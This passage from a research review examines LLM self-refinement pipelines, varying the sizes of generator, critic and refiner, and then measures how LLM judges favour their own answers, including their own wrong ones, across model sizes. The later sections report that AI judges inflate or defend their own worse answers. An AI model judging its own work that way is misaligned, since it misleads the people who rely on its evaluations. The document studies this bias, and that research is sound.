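*RefineBench* shows a similar gap between the two designs. In their reasoning modes, Qwen3-30B-A3B and the dense Qwen3-32B started at nearly the same level, 13.0% and 13.5%, but reached 64.4% and 76.0% with guidance. Results on both benchmarks suggest that the small number of active parameters limits how well the MoE model revises, even when its first answers are about as good as the dense model's. But training can make up the difference, as a later reasoning version of the same MoE model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507,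 reached 77.5% with guidance, slightly more than the dense model.

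## Experiments that vary the size of the generator, critic and refiner

When one model drafts, criticises and revises, researchers can't tell from its final score which of the three jobs is limited by its size. Yang, Harris and colleagues therefore varied the size of the model in one role at a time. Shrinking the generator or the refiner lowered scores sharply, while shrinking the critic usually had much less effect. The refiner result is convincing, but the critic result may partly reflect how the study ran its critics, and it conflicts with other experiments on critic size.

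### Changing one role at a time

The six Qwen3 models have 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the four Gemma 3 models have 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion. In the critic sweep, for example, the largest model in the family is always the generator and the refiner, while the critic varies across all the sizes. Every pipeline runs for one round.

The five tasks were planning meetings (the share of plans that break no constraint), summarising news (the share of reference highlights covered), grid puzzles (the share of cells filled correctly), program optimisation (the share of programs that run faster and still work) and writing a missing sentence in a story (a score from GPT-4). There were 320 puzzles and 500 examples for each of the other tasks. The table gives the difference between the highest and lowest scores in each sweep, in percentage points for all tasks except stories.

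| Task | Family | Generator | Critic | Refiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings | Qwen3 | 16.0 | 9.0 | 32.0 |
| Meetings | Gemma 3 | 24.0 | 8.0 | 34.0 |
| Summaries | Qwen3 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 23.4 |
| Summaries | Gemma 3 | 25.1 | 6.3 | 16.8 |
| Puzzles | Qwen3 | 8.7 | 3.9 | 13.4 |
| Puzzles | Gemma 3 | 27.6 | 5.8 | 17.5 |
| Programs | Qwen3 | 28.0 | 4.0 | 50.0 |
| Programs | Gemma 3 | 37.5 | 5.0 | 17.0 |
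| Stories | Qwen3 | 2.79 | 0.56 | 5.61 |
| Stories | Gemma 3 | 2.46 | 0.63 | 4.36 |

The critic has the smallest range in every row. With Qwen3, the refiner matters more than the generator on all five tasks, but with Gemma 3 the generator matters more on three of them. Critic size isn't always negligible, since the critic's range on summaries with Qwen3 is 8 points, close to the generator's 10.

Some of the smaller ranges may be mostly chance. If critic size had no effect and the six scores were independent, 500 examples would still produce an average range of up to 5.7 points. The real figure should be lower, because all the critics worked on the same drafts. (Gemma 3's 37.5 can't be the exact difference between two percentages of 500 programs, which would be a multiple of 0.2. Either the researchers rounded the scores or they used fewer programs.)

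Most of these pipelines are not self-refinement in the strict sense. A 0.6-billion-parameter critic that reads a 32-billion-parameter model's draft is evaluating another model's output, so self-bias doesn't apply. The sweeps therefore show how much ability each role requires, but not whether larger models show less self-bias. All ten models are also dense, so the sweeps can't separate the effects of total and active parameters.

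### A tiny critic against no critic

To find out whether the critique helps or only the extra pass, Yang, Harris and colleagues also ran pipelines in which the refiner revised the draft without any feedback:

Critique gain = score with the 0.6-billion critic − score with no critic

They averaged this gain separately over the sizes in the generator sweep and the sizes in the refiner sweep. The last column repeats the critic's range for comparison.

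| Task (Qwen3) | Gain, generator sweep | Gain, refiner sweep | Range across critic sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 9.67 | 10.34 | 9.00 |
| Summaries | 4.56 | 5.21 | 8.00 |
| Puzzles | 7.97 | 7.86 | 3.89 |
| Programs | 9.03 | 11.06 | 4.00 |
| Stories | 3.71 | 4.01 | 0.56 |

Adding a critic mattered at least twice as much as the critic's size on puzzles, programs and stories. On summaries, the choice of size may matter more than adding the smallest critic.

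A positive critique gain doesn't mean that the final answer is better than the draft, because the gain is the score of an answer revised with feedback minus the score of one revised without it. If revising without feedback makes answers worse, a critic can produce a large gain just by limiting the decline. This may have happened on stories, where the gain from a tiny critic exceeded the 2.79-point gap between the best and worst generators.

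Such a small model may be useful as a critic because its feedback on puzzles was misleading only slightly more often than the largest model's. The researchers rated critiques by hand from 1 to 5, where 1 and 2 meant misleading and 3 to 5 meant harmless or better. Of the smallest critic's feedback, 64% scored 3 or higher, compared with 70% for the largest critic's. These percentages imply about 50 critiques per model, so the gap is three critiques. The larger critic's main advantage was finding more of the errors, as with Nancy's meeting in the planning example, but these percentages don't reflect that because they group partial critiques with complete ones.

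The other explanation is that the refiner doesn't use the extra information. *Feedback Friction* (2025) supports this. In its experiments, a feedback model with near-complete reference answers told a solver what was wrong, but the solver's accuracy levelled off below what such feedback should have allowed. Most of the remaining errors came from the solver's failure to act on the feedback rather than from faulty feedback.

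The study's 700-token cap on every output may also have limited the large critics, because it left little room to check a plan or program step by step. *DeepCritic* (2025) found that models with stronger reasoning were also better critics, so a large critic's advantage might grow with a higher cap.

Flaws in the prompts printed in the paper may also have affected the results. In the example for the program critic, the code under review already counts the values in one pass, but the feedback describes the slow loop in the original code and recommends counting in one pass. If critics of every size imitated that example, their critiques would have been similar for a reason unrelated to size. The examples for the meeting and puzzle generators contain wrong answers, which may have made the drafts worse and left more to fix in revision.

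### Small refiners that damage good drafts

When the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was both generator and critic, the refined answers scored below the unrevised draft in 12 of the 30 combinations of task and refiner size. This happened in 9 of 30 combinations with the 14-billion model in both roles, 8 of 30 with the 8-billion model, and 8 of 20 with the largest Gemma 3. In all of these cases, the refiner was smaller than the generator. The count fell as the Qwen3 generator shrank, as expected from the break-even point, because smaller generators write weaker drafts.

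Yang, Harris and colleagues then examined 50 failures of the 0.6-billion-parameter refiner. In each one, its answer was worse than both the draft and the version that the 32-billion-parameter refiner produced from the same draft and critique. In 41 cases, the critique was not misleading, but the small refiner changed correct parts of the answer when revising in response to it, for example by moving correctly placed items in a puzzle grid. In the other nine, it followed bad advice that the large refiner ignored.

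The 41 cases show that good feedback does not guarantee a good refinement. The ratio of 41 to 9 is less reliable, because the sample includes only cases where the large refiner did better. This excludes critiques that misled both refiners equally, so misleading critiques probably cause a larger share of all failures than the 18% seen here.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, also found that refiners differ greatly when given the same feedback. They planted errors in good answers to 500 difficult requests, then asked Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-8B to improve the answers with and without simulated user feedback about the error.

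| Refiner | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% |

Even with feedback, Qwen3-8B fixed fewer errors than Gemini, the stronger refiner, did without it. But Qwen3-8B gained far more from feedback, 35 points compared with 9 for Gemini, because it could find so few of the errors on its own. The comparison favors Gemini somewhat, since Gemini had also planted the errors. In real conversations, where users supplied the feedback, the share of errors fixed rose from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen3-8B. Those figures are less reliable, because the automatic judge of whether a revision had fixed the problem agreed only weakly with people.

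### What a smaller critic saves

A pipeline of three 32-billion-parameter models runs 96 billion parameters per token, if every role handles the same number of tokens. Replacing the critic with the 0.6-billion model cuts this by about a third, to 64.6 billion. The resulting loss in score can't exceed the range of scores in the critic sweep, which is 9 points on meetings, 8 on summaries, about 4 on puzzles and programs, and 0.56 on stories. Shrinking the refiner instead would save as much computation but could lose up to 32 points on meetings and 50 on programs.

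Adding a tiny critic where there was none gives the clearest benefit for the parameters added. It increases the number of parameters run by less than 1%, from 64 billion to 64.6 billion, for an average gain of 4 to 11 points. Using a separate small critic doesn't save memory, because a single 32-billion-parameter model can play all three roles and the critic is one more model to load.

The study doesn't compare refinement with other uses of the same computation. The 96 billion parameters would also be enough to generate three independent drafts with the largest model and take a vote among them. This kind of voting beat debate in Huang and colleagues' tests, so it could well beat all of these pipelines on tasks with a single right answer.

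Developers can also assign the roles by skill instead of size. In *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2025) searched for the best combination of generator, critic and refiner among ten models. When predicting a program's output, the chosen combination scored 95%, compared with 89% for the best single model in all three roles. On the word-list task, it scored 84% against 75%. The second comparison used only about 100 questions, so the true advantage could be much smaller or larger. The paper doesn't isolate the effect of size, but it shows that the best model for one role isn't always the best for another.

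### Experiments that disagree about critics

*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) paired each of three sizes of critic with each of three sizes of generator, using Qwen2.5-Coder models on competition programming problems. The critics also saw the results of running the code. The table gives the relative change in the number of problems solved.

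| Generator | 7B critic | 14B critic | 32B critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | −33% | +22% | −11% |
| 14B | −9% | −9% | +9% |
| 32B | 0% | +30% | +50% |

Xie and colleagues conclude that small critics often do harm, and that a critic less capable than its generator typically lowers the score. Their figures don't support the second claim. Of the three pairs in which the critic was smaller than the generator, one got worse, one stayed the same and one improved by 30%. The table is also very noisy. Its percentages are all multiples of a ninth, an eleventh or a tenth, which suggests that the generators initially solved only about 9, 11 and 10 problems. The largest change, +50%, would then be five problems, and a change of −9% would be one.

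Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) argue, by contrast, in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* that a weak critic can help a stronger model. When a 3.8-billion-parameter model critiqued answers from the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, the share that followed formatting instructions rose from 61.6% to 72.1% after revision. The gains on harder reasoning were slight. Scores rose by 1.5 points on graduate-level science questions, and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved two more of 60 competition maths problems after critiques from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

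Much of the gain on formatting probably came from the second attempt itself. When Jin and colleagues deliberately reused critiques that had turned a right answer wrong, Phi-4 still satisfied 88.0% of the formatting requests at least once in 16 tries, compared with 77.8% without revision. They didn't test revision without a critique or with a larger critic, so the experiment shows only that answers can improve when the critic is small.

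When critics are tested directly, larger ones do better. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) trained three Qwen2.5 models to criticise solutions and scored how well they identified errors, out of 100. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 12.5, the 7-billion model 29.9 and the 72-billion model 45.1. These results contradict the idea that critiques hardly improve with size, though a refiner may fail to use much of the improvement.

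Training can matter more than a critic's size. *DeepCritic* raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score for judging solutions from 34.1 to 63.5, and a version with better training data beat GPT-4o on five of six test sets. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025), a trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 critic produced better refinements than the ordinary 70-billion-parameter version. Xie and colleagues' trained 32-billion-parameter critic raised GPT-4o's score on the programming problems from 20.6% to 23.0% in one round, while GPT-4o's own critiques raised it only to 21.0%. We can therefore infer little from untrained critics of different sizes about what a small specialised critic could do.

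Critic size may matter more when the critic also decides whether to revise. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2024), in *Small Language Models Need Strong Verifiers to Self-Correct Reasoning*, trained models with up to 13 billion parameters to correct their own reasoning. The models improved notably when a verifier based on GPT-4 chose which answers to correct, but did less well when they made that choice themselves. Yang, Harris and colleagues' pipeline revises every draft, so its results don't reflect a large critic's ability to recognise an answer that is already right.

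### The gap between generating and verifying

Before these experiments, the standard evidence on scale came from Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*. They measured how much a model's answers improve when a verifier filters them. If J is the average accuracy of all the generator's answers and J′ the average accuracy of those that the verifier keeps, then:

- Generation-verification gap = J′ − J
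- Relative gap = (J′ − J) / (1 − J)

They calculated the relative gap for each question and averaged the results. If filtering raises accuracy on a question from 60% to 70%, the gap is 10 points and the relative gap is 25%. If it raises accuracy from 95% to 97%, the gap is 2 points but the relative gap is 40%.

Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from base models, which had no instruction training, and had each model score its own answers. On maths, the relative gap grew steadily with pre-training computation, at least when the model reasoned before scoring. The absolute gap showed no such trend. For four Qwen2 models that reasoned before scoring, it was 0.64 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 2.78 at 1.5 billion, 1.97 at 7 billion and 2.08 at 72 billion. The often-repeated finding that self-verification improves with scale therefore holds only relative to the room left for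 improvement. Pre-training computation also depends on the amount of training data, so it does not measure model size alone.

Their statement that the smallest models can't improve themselves is also too strong. They give the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model as an example, but in one of their tables its gap was positive under all three scoring methods. The gap reached 3.39 points when the model labelled answers correct or incorrect, which was more than the 72-billion-parameter model gained with the same method.

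Size mattered more on sudoku, where filtering raised the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model's accuracy on small puzzles from 8.8% to about 26%, while the three smaller models gained nothing. On trivia, no Qwen2 model gained as much as one point, presumably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) qualifies that explanation with the finding that eight models trained on invented facts could recognise a correct statement before they could produce the answer themselves. But the researchers gave the models the correct answer to check, and a model filtering its own answers may never have produced it.

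Newer models seem not to follow this pattern. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that Qwen3 and DeepSeek reasoning models gained very little from filtering their own answers. Within a family, larger verifiers were more accurate overall, but often no better at rejecting wrong answers. Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models already check their work while answering, noting that phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. They describe their result as an apparent contradiction of Song and colleagues, but the conflict is smaller than it appears because Lu and colleagues measured the absolute gain, for which Song and colleagues also found no trend.

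Song and colleagues also varied the generator and verifier separately. The gap grew with a more capable verifier and shrank with a more capable generator, whose mistakes are harder to spot. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the second effect by having 15 models check one another's answers. On maths, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B.

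A verifier's ability mattered most on problems of medium difficulty. On hard maths problems, accuracy levelled off at about 65% however capable the verifier was. With strong generators, GPT-4o had little advantage over a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, mainly because neither helped much. This may partly explain why critic size made so little difference in the experiments by Yang, Harris and colleagues. In their main critic sweeps, the generator was always the largest model in its family, so its errors would have been the hardest for any critic to catch. Repeating the sweep with a 0.6-billion-parameter generator would test this.

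## Pairwise tests of self-preference in small and large models

Whether self-preference grows or shrinks with model size depends on which verdicts a study counts. Larger judges wrongly pick their own answers less often overall, mainly because they give fewer wrong answers. When their own answer is the worse one, though, they are more likely than smaller judges to pick it. Most of this tendency disappears after controlling for how the same judge treats other models' wrong answers, but some remains, especially in the larger Qwen and Llama models.

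### Eleven judges against seven opponents

Chen, Wei and colleagues tested 11 dense open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters as judges. Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven models, which ranged from Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. The tasks were 500 competition maths problems (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) and a set of short programming problems (MBPP+), so an answer key or program tests could show whether each answer was correct. The judges gave each verdict as a single token, without reasoning first.

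The table gives results on MATH500, in percent. The first three columns of figures are averages over the seven opponents.

| Judge | Picks itself | Legitimate ratio | Harmful propensity | Harmful propensity, GPT-4o only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.7 | 84.0 | 57.5 | 36.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35.5 | 93.5 | 56.9 | 51.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 31.9 | 95.2 | 59.5 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 51.3 | 97.7 | 71.0 | 33.3 |
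| Qwen2.5 72B | 55.2 | 97.3 | 86.2 | 53.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.9 | 51.8 | 32.7 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 76.1 | 29.5 | 19.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40.6 | 90.5 | 39.4 | 20.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.3 | 96.6 | 34.3 | 20.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 15.0 | 70.9 | 56.5 | 43.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 26.5 | 81.2 | 63.6 | 42.1 |

Larger judges picked their own answers much more often, and those choices were usually correct. On questions where exactly one of the two answers was correct, Qwen2.5-72B identified it 92.4% of the time and Qwen2.5-3B 54.1%. The smallest judges seldom picked their own answers, presumably because most of their verdicts were ties.

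However, judges that prefer their own answers are usually right only when their opponents are weak. When Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer over GPT-4o's on the contested MMLU questions, it was right 45% of the time. Ten of the eleven judges were right less than half the time when they picked their own answers over GPT-4o's on these questions.

Harmful propensity is how often a judge picks its own answer when that answer is worse. On MATH500, it rose with size in the Qwen family but hardly changed in the Llama family. On MMLU, it rose in both, from 53.7% to 73.5% between the smallest and largest Qwen judges and from 30.1% to 73.4% between Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.3-70B. The pattern was weak on programming, where the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models scored 67.6% and 44.1%, so model version mattered as much as size.

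### Inside the 86% figure

The most striking result, that Qwen2.5-72B picked its own wrong maths answer 86% of the time, is an average across seven opponents. The rate was 100% against five of them, 53.3% against GPT-4o and 50.0% against Mistral-Small. The average weights each opponent equally, however few cases it contributed. Mistral-7B contributed at most six cases, because the judge erred on only 1.2% of the questions in that pairing, and there were at most 500 questions.

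The rise with judge size also comes mainly from the weaker opponents. Against GPT-4o alone, neither the Qwen nor the Llama judges show a steady trend on MATH500. On MMLU, harmful propensity against GPT-4o falls from 58.7% for the smallest Qwen judge to 20.7% for the largest, though it rises against Mistral-Small.

Two of the tables also contradict each other under the paper's definitions. Against Phi-3.5 on MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B has a legitimate ratio of 100%, meaning it never picked itself when Phi-3.5 was right, but also a harmful propensity of 100%, meaning it always did. The tables probably treat ties differently, with harmful propensity based on a forced choice between the two answers. That would also explain how Qwen2.5-3B could pick itself in only 1.7% of all comparisons and still have a harmful propensity of 57.5%. The harmful propensity figures may still be comparable between judges,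 but they shouldn't be read as the share of cases in which a judge would pick its own answer if it were free to declare a tie.

### The same judges with another model's wrong answer

Roytburg and colleagues reran these tests with the control described earlier, which replaces the judge's own losing answer with another model's. The measured harmful self-preference fell by 89.6% on average, and half of the results lost statistical significance.

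Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong maths answers a 99.6% chance of beating Mistral-7B's right ones. But it gave other models' wrong answers a 94.7% chance, so it was rejecting almost anything from Mistral-7B, whoever wrote the alternative. Against GPT-4o's right answers, it gave its own wrong answers a 40.6% chance and other models' wrong answers 17.6%, a gap that is harder to explain without some preference for its own answers.

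This table gives what remained after the control, in percentage points, with the number of failures tested in brackets.

| Judge | MATH500 | MMLU | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | −1.5 (71) | 2.8 (173) | −0.4 (107) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.4 (29) | 10.3 (111) | 6.6 (73) |
| Qwen2.5 14B | −2.8 (28) | 12.9 (70) | 6.9 (72) |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 12.4 (24) | 17.1 (66) | 0.5 (56) |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 20.0 (20) | 19.3 (50) | 10.3 (45) |
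| Llama 3.2 3B | −5.1 (144) | −12.6 (210) | −0.3 (147) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −4.7 (129) | 0.3 (145) | 1.0 (107) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −2.1 (73) | 7.3 (109) | 6.5 (83) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −3.8 (50) | 23.3 (58) | 9.0 (63) |
| Gemma 2 9B | −1.6 (106) | −5.9 (119) | 0.0 (104) |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1.4 (99) | 0.9 (123) | 8.4 (65) |

On MATH500, residual self-preference is close to zero or slightly below it in every Llama and Gemma result. On MMLU, it rises with each increase in model size in the Qwen family and from the small to the large Llama models. These MMLU results are the best evidence that self-preference itself, and not just difficulty with hard questions, grows with size.

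The MATH500 figure for Qwen2.5-72B is based on 20 failures. If these are independent, the reported p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly 10 to 30 points. This interval excludes zero but is too wide to show that the 72B model differs from the 32B model.

The rise with size also holds under the two stricter matching rules described earlier, though it is smaller and noisier than in the main table. With substitutes from only the two models closest to the judge in accuracy, the residuals for the Qwen judges, averaged over the three tasks, were −0.6, −3.7, 2.7, 3.9 and 7.9 points from smallest to largest, with standard errors of about 2 to 4. When the substitutes had to give the same wrong answer as the judge, the 32- and 72-billion-parameter models had residuals of 11.8 and 7.9 points, while the smaller three were at or below zero.

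### Where the text and tables disagree

The 89.6% average matches the simple mean of 50 results in the main table, which cover every dataset except two of news summaries. Negative residuals pull up this mean because they count as reductions of more than 100%. For example, the text describes a 98.76% average reduction on MATH500 as a near-total collapse, but Qwen2.5-72B kept 37% of its original figure. Capping each reduction at 100% lowers the overall average to about 85%, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on reductions above 100%.

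Some statements in the text don't match the table. In the text, five of the eleven judges are at or below zero on MATH500, but in the table seven are. For open-ended requests, Llama-3.1-8B falls from 49% to 3.2% in the text, the second-lowest result, but from 39.1% to 6.8% in the table, where four judges are lower. An appendix gives Gemma-2-27B an average residual of −6.8 points over the three tasks above, but its three results in the main table average +3.6. The tables are safer to rely on because they at least give each result with its sample size, but small differences between judges deserve little trust.

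The news summaries provide the only results for closed judges. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo had residuals between −18 and −23 points, so they were less likely to pick their own losing summaries than other models'. The substitutes for GPT-4 included Llama-3.1-405B and DeepSeek-V3, which may have written better summaries. GPT-5 supplied the oracle labels, which show only which summary lost, not by how much.

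### Open-ended requests

In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models have less self-preference. They used 500 examples each from a set of general requests (AlpacaEval), a German–English translation test and a test of truthfulness. They capped answers to the general requests at 200 words to reduce the effect of length. Their DBG score, introduced earlier, is the win rate a judge gives itself minus the win rate the three oracles give it.

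In the main size comparison, Qwen2.5 judges compared their own answers to the general requests with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's. The DBG score was 41.7 points for the 0.5-billion-parameter judge, 2.1 for the 14-billion one and 2.6 for the 32-billion one. But the smallest judge would also score 41.7 if it chose at random and its answers deserved to win 8.3% of the time, which is plausible for a model that small against one with 70 billion parameters.

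Roytburg and colleagues reused this study's answers and oracle labels, and their control confirms the suspicion. The table shows how likely each Qwen2.5 judge was to pick a losing answer over one from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

| Judge | Own losing answer | Other models' losing answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| 1.5B | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
| 3B | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
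| 7B | 35.8% | 32.5% | 3.3 |
| 14B | 24.9% | 15.7% | 9.2 |
| 32B | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 |

The smallest judge couldn't tell good answers from bad ones, so it had no detectable preference for its own. Larger judges were much better at rejecting other models' losing answers, but improved less at rejecting their own. Residual self-preference therefore rose with size, even though harmful self-preference fell.

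Part of that rise may come from the substitutes. When a 32-billion-parameter model loses to a 70-billion-parameter one, it probably loses narrowly, and a fair judge should find its answer harder to reject than a much worse one. Roytburg and colleagues ran checks with more closely matched substitutes on maths, knowledge and programming, but not on these requests.

Chen, Wang and colleagues also paired the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, which lack instruction training. The smaller model had a DBG score of 21.6 points and the larger one 0.4. When a later experiment removed one of the three oracles, the scores for the same answers were 18.7 and 3.3. Both pairs of scores add up to 22.0 because changing the oracle shifts measured bias from one model to the other without changing how much the two judges disagree. This shift is too small to explain the gap between the models, but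 the score of 0.4 is not evidence that the larger model is almost free of bias.

Self-preference depended on instruction training as well as size. When Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-trained version judged each other's answers, the base model had a DBG score of 25.6 points and the trained one 0.2. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct slightly underrated its own answers against those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, giving them a win rate of 52.3% when the oracles gave them 54.5%.

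The study's three closed judges were harder to assess. Each gave inconsistent verdicts on more than 45% of the pairs, for example by changing its choice when the order of the answers was swapped. On the remaining pairs, Claude 3.5 Haiku picked its own answer 96.6% of the time, while the oracles gave it a win rate of 88.0%. This gap may not reflect self-preference, because dropping inconsistent verdicts probably removes the closest pairs, where even a fair judge would have picked its own answer less often.

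### Reasoning before the verdict

Chen, Wei and colleagues found that harmful self-preference falls when the judge reasons first. They tested five judges with no reasoning and with a short written analysis of roughly 100 to 600 tokens. To test long reasoning, they used five DeepSeek-R1 models, built on similar Llama and Qwen models, that wrote up to about 1,700 tokens. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the short-reasoning test with their control and found no consistent benefit. The table gives unweighted averages over the five judges.

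| | MATH500 | MMLU | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chen, Wei and colleagues: harmful propensity** | | | |
| No reasoning | 50.2% | 65.9% | 52.2% |
| Short reasoning | 29.3% | 54.1% | 32.0% |
| Long reasoning | 21.7% | 48.8% | 11.1% |
| **Roytburg and colleagues: harmful self-preference before the control** | | | |
| No reasoning | 37.8% | 56.3% | 30.9% |
| Short reasoning | 36.9% | 60.2% | 28.7% |
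| **Roytburg and colleagues: residual, in points** | | | |
| No reasoning | 2.1 | 12.8 | 4.8 |
| Short reasoning | 8.5 | 2.7 | 2.1 |

The two studies' results differ even before the control. Short reasoning cuts harmful propensity on MATH500 by 21 points in Chen, Wei and colleagues' results, but makes almost no difference in Roytburg and colleagues'. One reason may be how they handle ties. In Chen, Wei and colleagues' measure, a judge that reasons its way to a tie no longer counts as picking itself, even though it has failed to recognise the better answer. Roytburg and colleagues instead use the probabilities of the possible verdicts.

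Roytburg and colleagues also describe reasoning as less useful than their tables suggest. They write that self-preference rose on MMLU. The uncontrolled figure did rise for four of the five judges, but the residual, the measure they recommend, fell for all five. Across the three tasks, the residual fell in 11 of 15 comparisons. The exceptions include large increases on MATH500, from 9.4 to 18.9 points for Qwen2.5-7B and from −2.8 to 18.4 for Qwen2.5-14B.

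None of these before-and-after comparisons isolates the effect of reasoning, because the sets of failures differ. On MMLU, Roytburg and colleagues tested 58 to 145 failures per judge without reasoning and 591 to 887 with it. The long-reasoning judges are different models from the ones they replace, so they gave different answers and failed on different questions. A better test would keep the answers fixed and change only whether the judge reasons.

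Reasoning models can still show self-preference on open-ended requests. Chen, Wang and colleagues compared three models built on Qwen2.5-32B, each judging its own answers against those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The DBG score was 2.6 points for the ordinary instruction-trained version, 4.8 for a DeepSeek-R1 version and 0.6 for the reasoning model QwQ-32B. (The paper's text attributes the 2.6 to Qwen2.5-72B, but its table lists it under the 32B model.) The gap between 2.6 and 4.8 amounts to only 11 of 500 questions. QwQ-32B had little room to inflate its win rate, since the oracles already put it at 92.4%.

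Reasoning by the judge also has a different effect from reasoning that comes with the answer. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found that seeing the answering model's reasoning could mislead a judge about whether the answer was correct. The judge accepted its own answers and another model's at similar rates, so the visible reasoning was a bigger problem than which model wrote the answer.

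Reasoning before judging probably helps on knowledge questions and programming, where most residuals decreased. The evidence on maths is contradictory, and nobody has shown that reasoning removes the largest judges' self-preference.

### Larger and newer judges

Reading comprehension tests give more support for the idea that self-preference rises with capability, and they use much larger samples. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, had five open-weight judges compare answers to multiple-choice questions about passages of around 4,200 words. The two smallest, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, underestimated how often their own answers were better. DeepSeek-V3 overestimated it, giving itself a win rate of 73% when the true rate was 66%. It was more accurate than Llama-4-Scout overall, but less accurate on the questions it had answered wrongly itself.

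Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to three of the five judges, each with over 2,000 failures. The residual was −7.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B, −6.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and +6.5 for Llama-4-Scout. Sampling error can't plausibly explain a difference this large. But the larger judges in this study are all mixture-of-experts models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from the effects of architecture and model generation.

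For current models, the best evidence comes from medicine. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers, which were shown in random order without the models' names. Rank bias is the average position that the seven other models give an answer minus the position given by the model that wrote it. If the others place an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it places it second, the rank bias is 3.

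If other models already rank a model's answer near the top, the model can rank it only slightly higher itself. The third column of figures, calculated from the published results, therefore gives each model's rank bias as a share of the maximum possible for that model.

| Judge | Tier | Rank bias | Share of maximum | Score bias (0–5 scale) | Ranks itself above rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | higher | 2.94 | 80% | +0.32 | 89.5% |
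| GPT-5.6 Terra | middle | 2.22 | 83% | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | higher | 0.97 | 96% | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | middle | 0.65 | 19% | −0.09 | 59.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | higher | 0.68 | 18% | +0.55 | 56.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | middle | 1.24 | 40% | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | higher | 0.73 | 13% | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | middle | 0.32 | 5% | 0.00 | 18.8% |

All eight judges favoured their own answers. The higher-tier model showed the stronger preference in three of the four families when measured by rank bias, but in only two when measured as a share of the maximum. In a second test with 200 simulated consultations, the higher-tier model had the larger average rank bias in all four families, but the difference was 0.05 positions or less for GPT and Gemini. Tier is only a rough substitute for size, which developers have not disclosed for the six closed models.

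These results overstate self-preference a little, since the other judges are biased too. When each of them moves its own answer up, it pushes the rest down, so even an impartial model would appear to have a rank bias of nearly 0.2. That is over half the figure for Qwen3.8 27B but makes little difference to the GPT models' figures. There are also no human verdicts yet. Claude Opus 5 almost always ranked its own answers first, but the other judges also preferred them to everyone else's, so it may usually have been right.

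A model can score its own answers low and still prefer them to others. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, but ranked them above 93.7% of the competing answers, so it must have judged its rivals even more harshly. Its scores alone would have suggested that it underrates its own work.

### Fewer mistakes, defended more often

Larger models can have less self-bias overall and still show more harmful self-preference, because the two measures use different denominators. An overall bias score averages over every answer, including the many that a large model gets right. Harmful propensity is measured only on the cases where the judge's own answer is worse, however few.

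The Qwen2.5 results on open-ended requests show how the two measures diverge. The two studies' combined figures indicate that the 0.5-billion-parameter judge lost about 92% of its comparisons but picked itself in half of those, which added about 46 points to its bias. It also rejected its own answer in about half of the remaining 8%, where that answer was better, which subtracted 4 points and left a bias of about 42. The 32-billion-parameter judge lost about 40% of its comparisons and picked itself in 22% of those, which added about 9 points. Its overall bias of 2.6 implies that it also rejected its own better answer often enough to cancel about 6 points, so its low bias came partly from mistakes in opposite directions.

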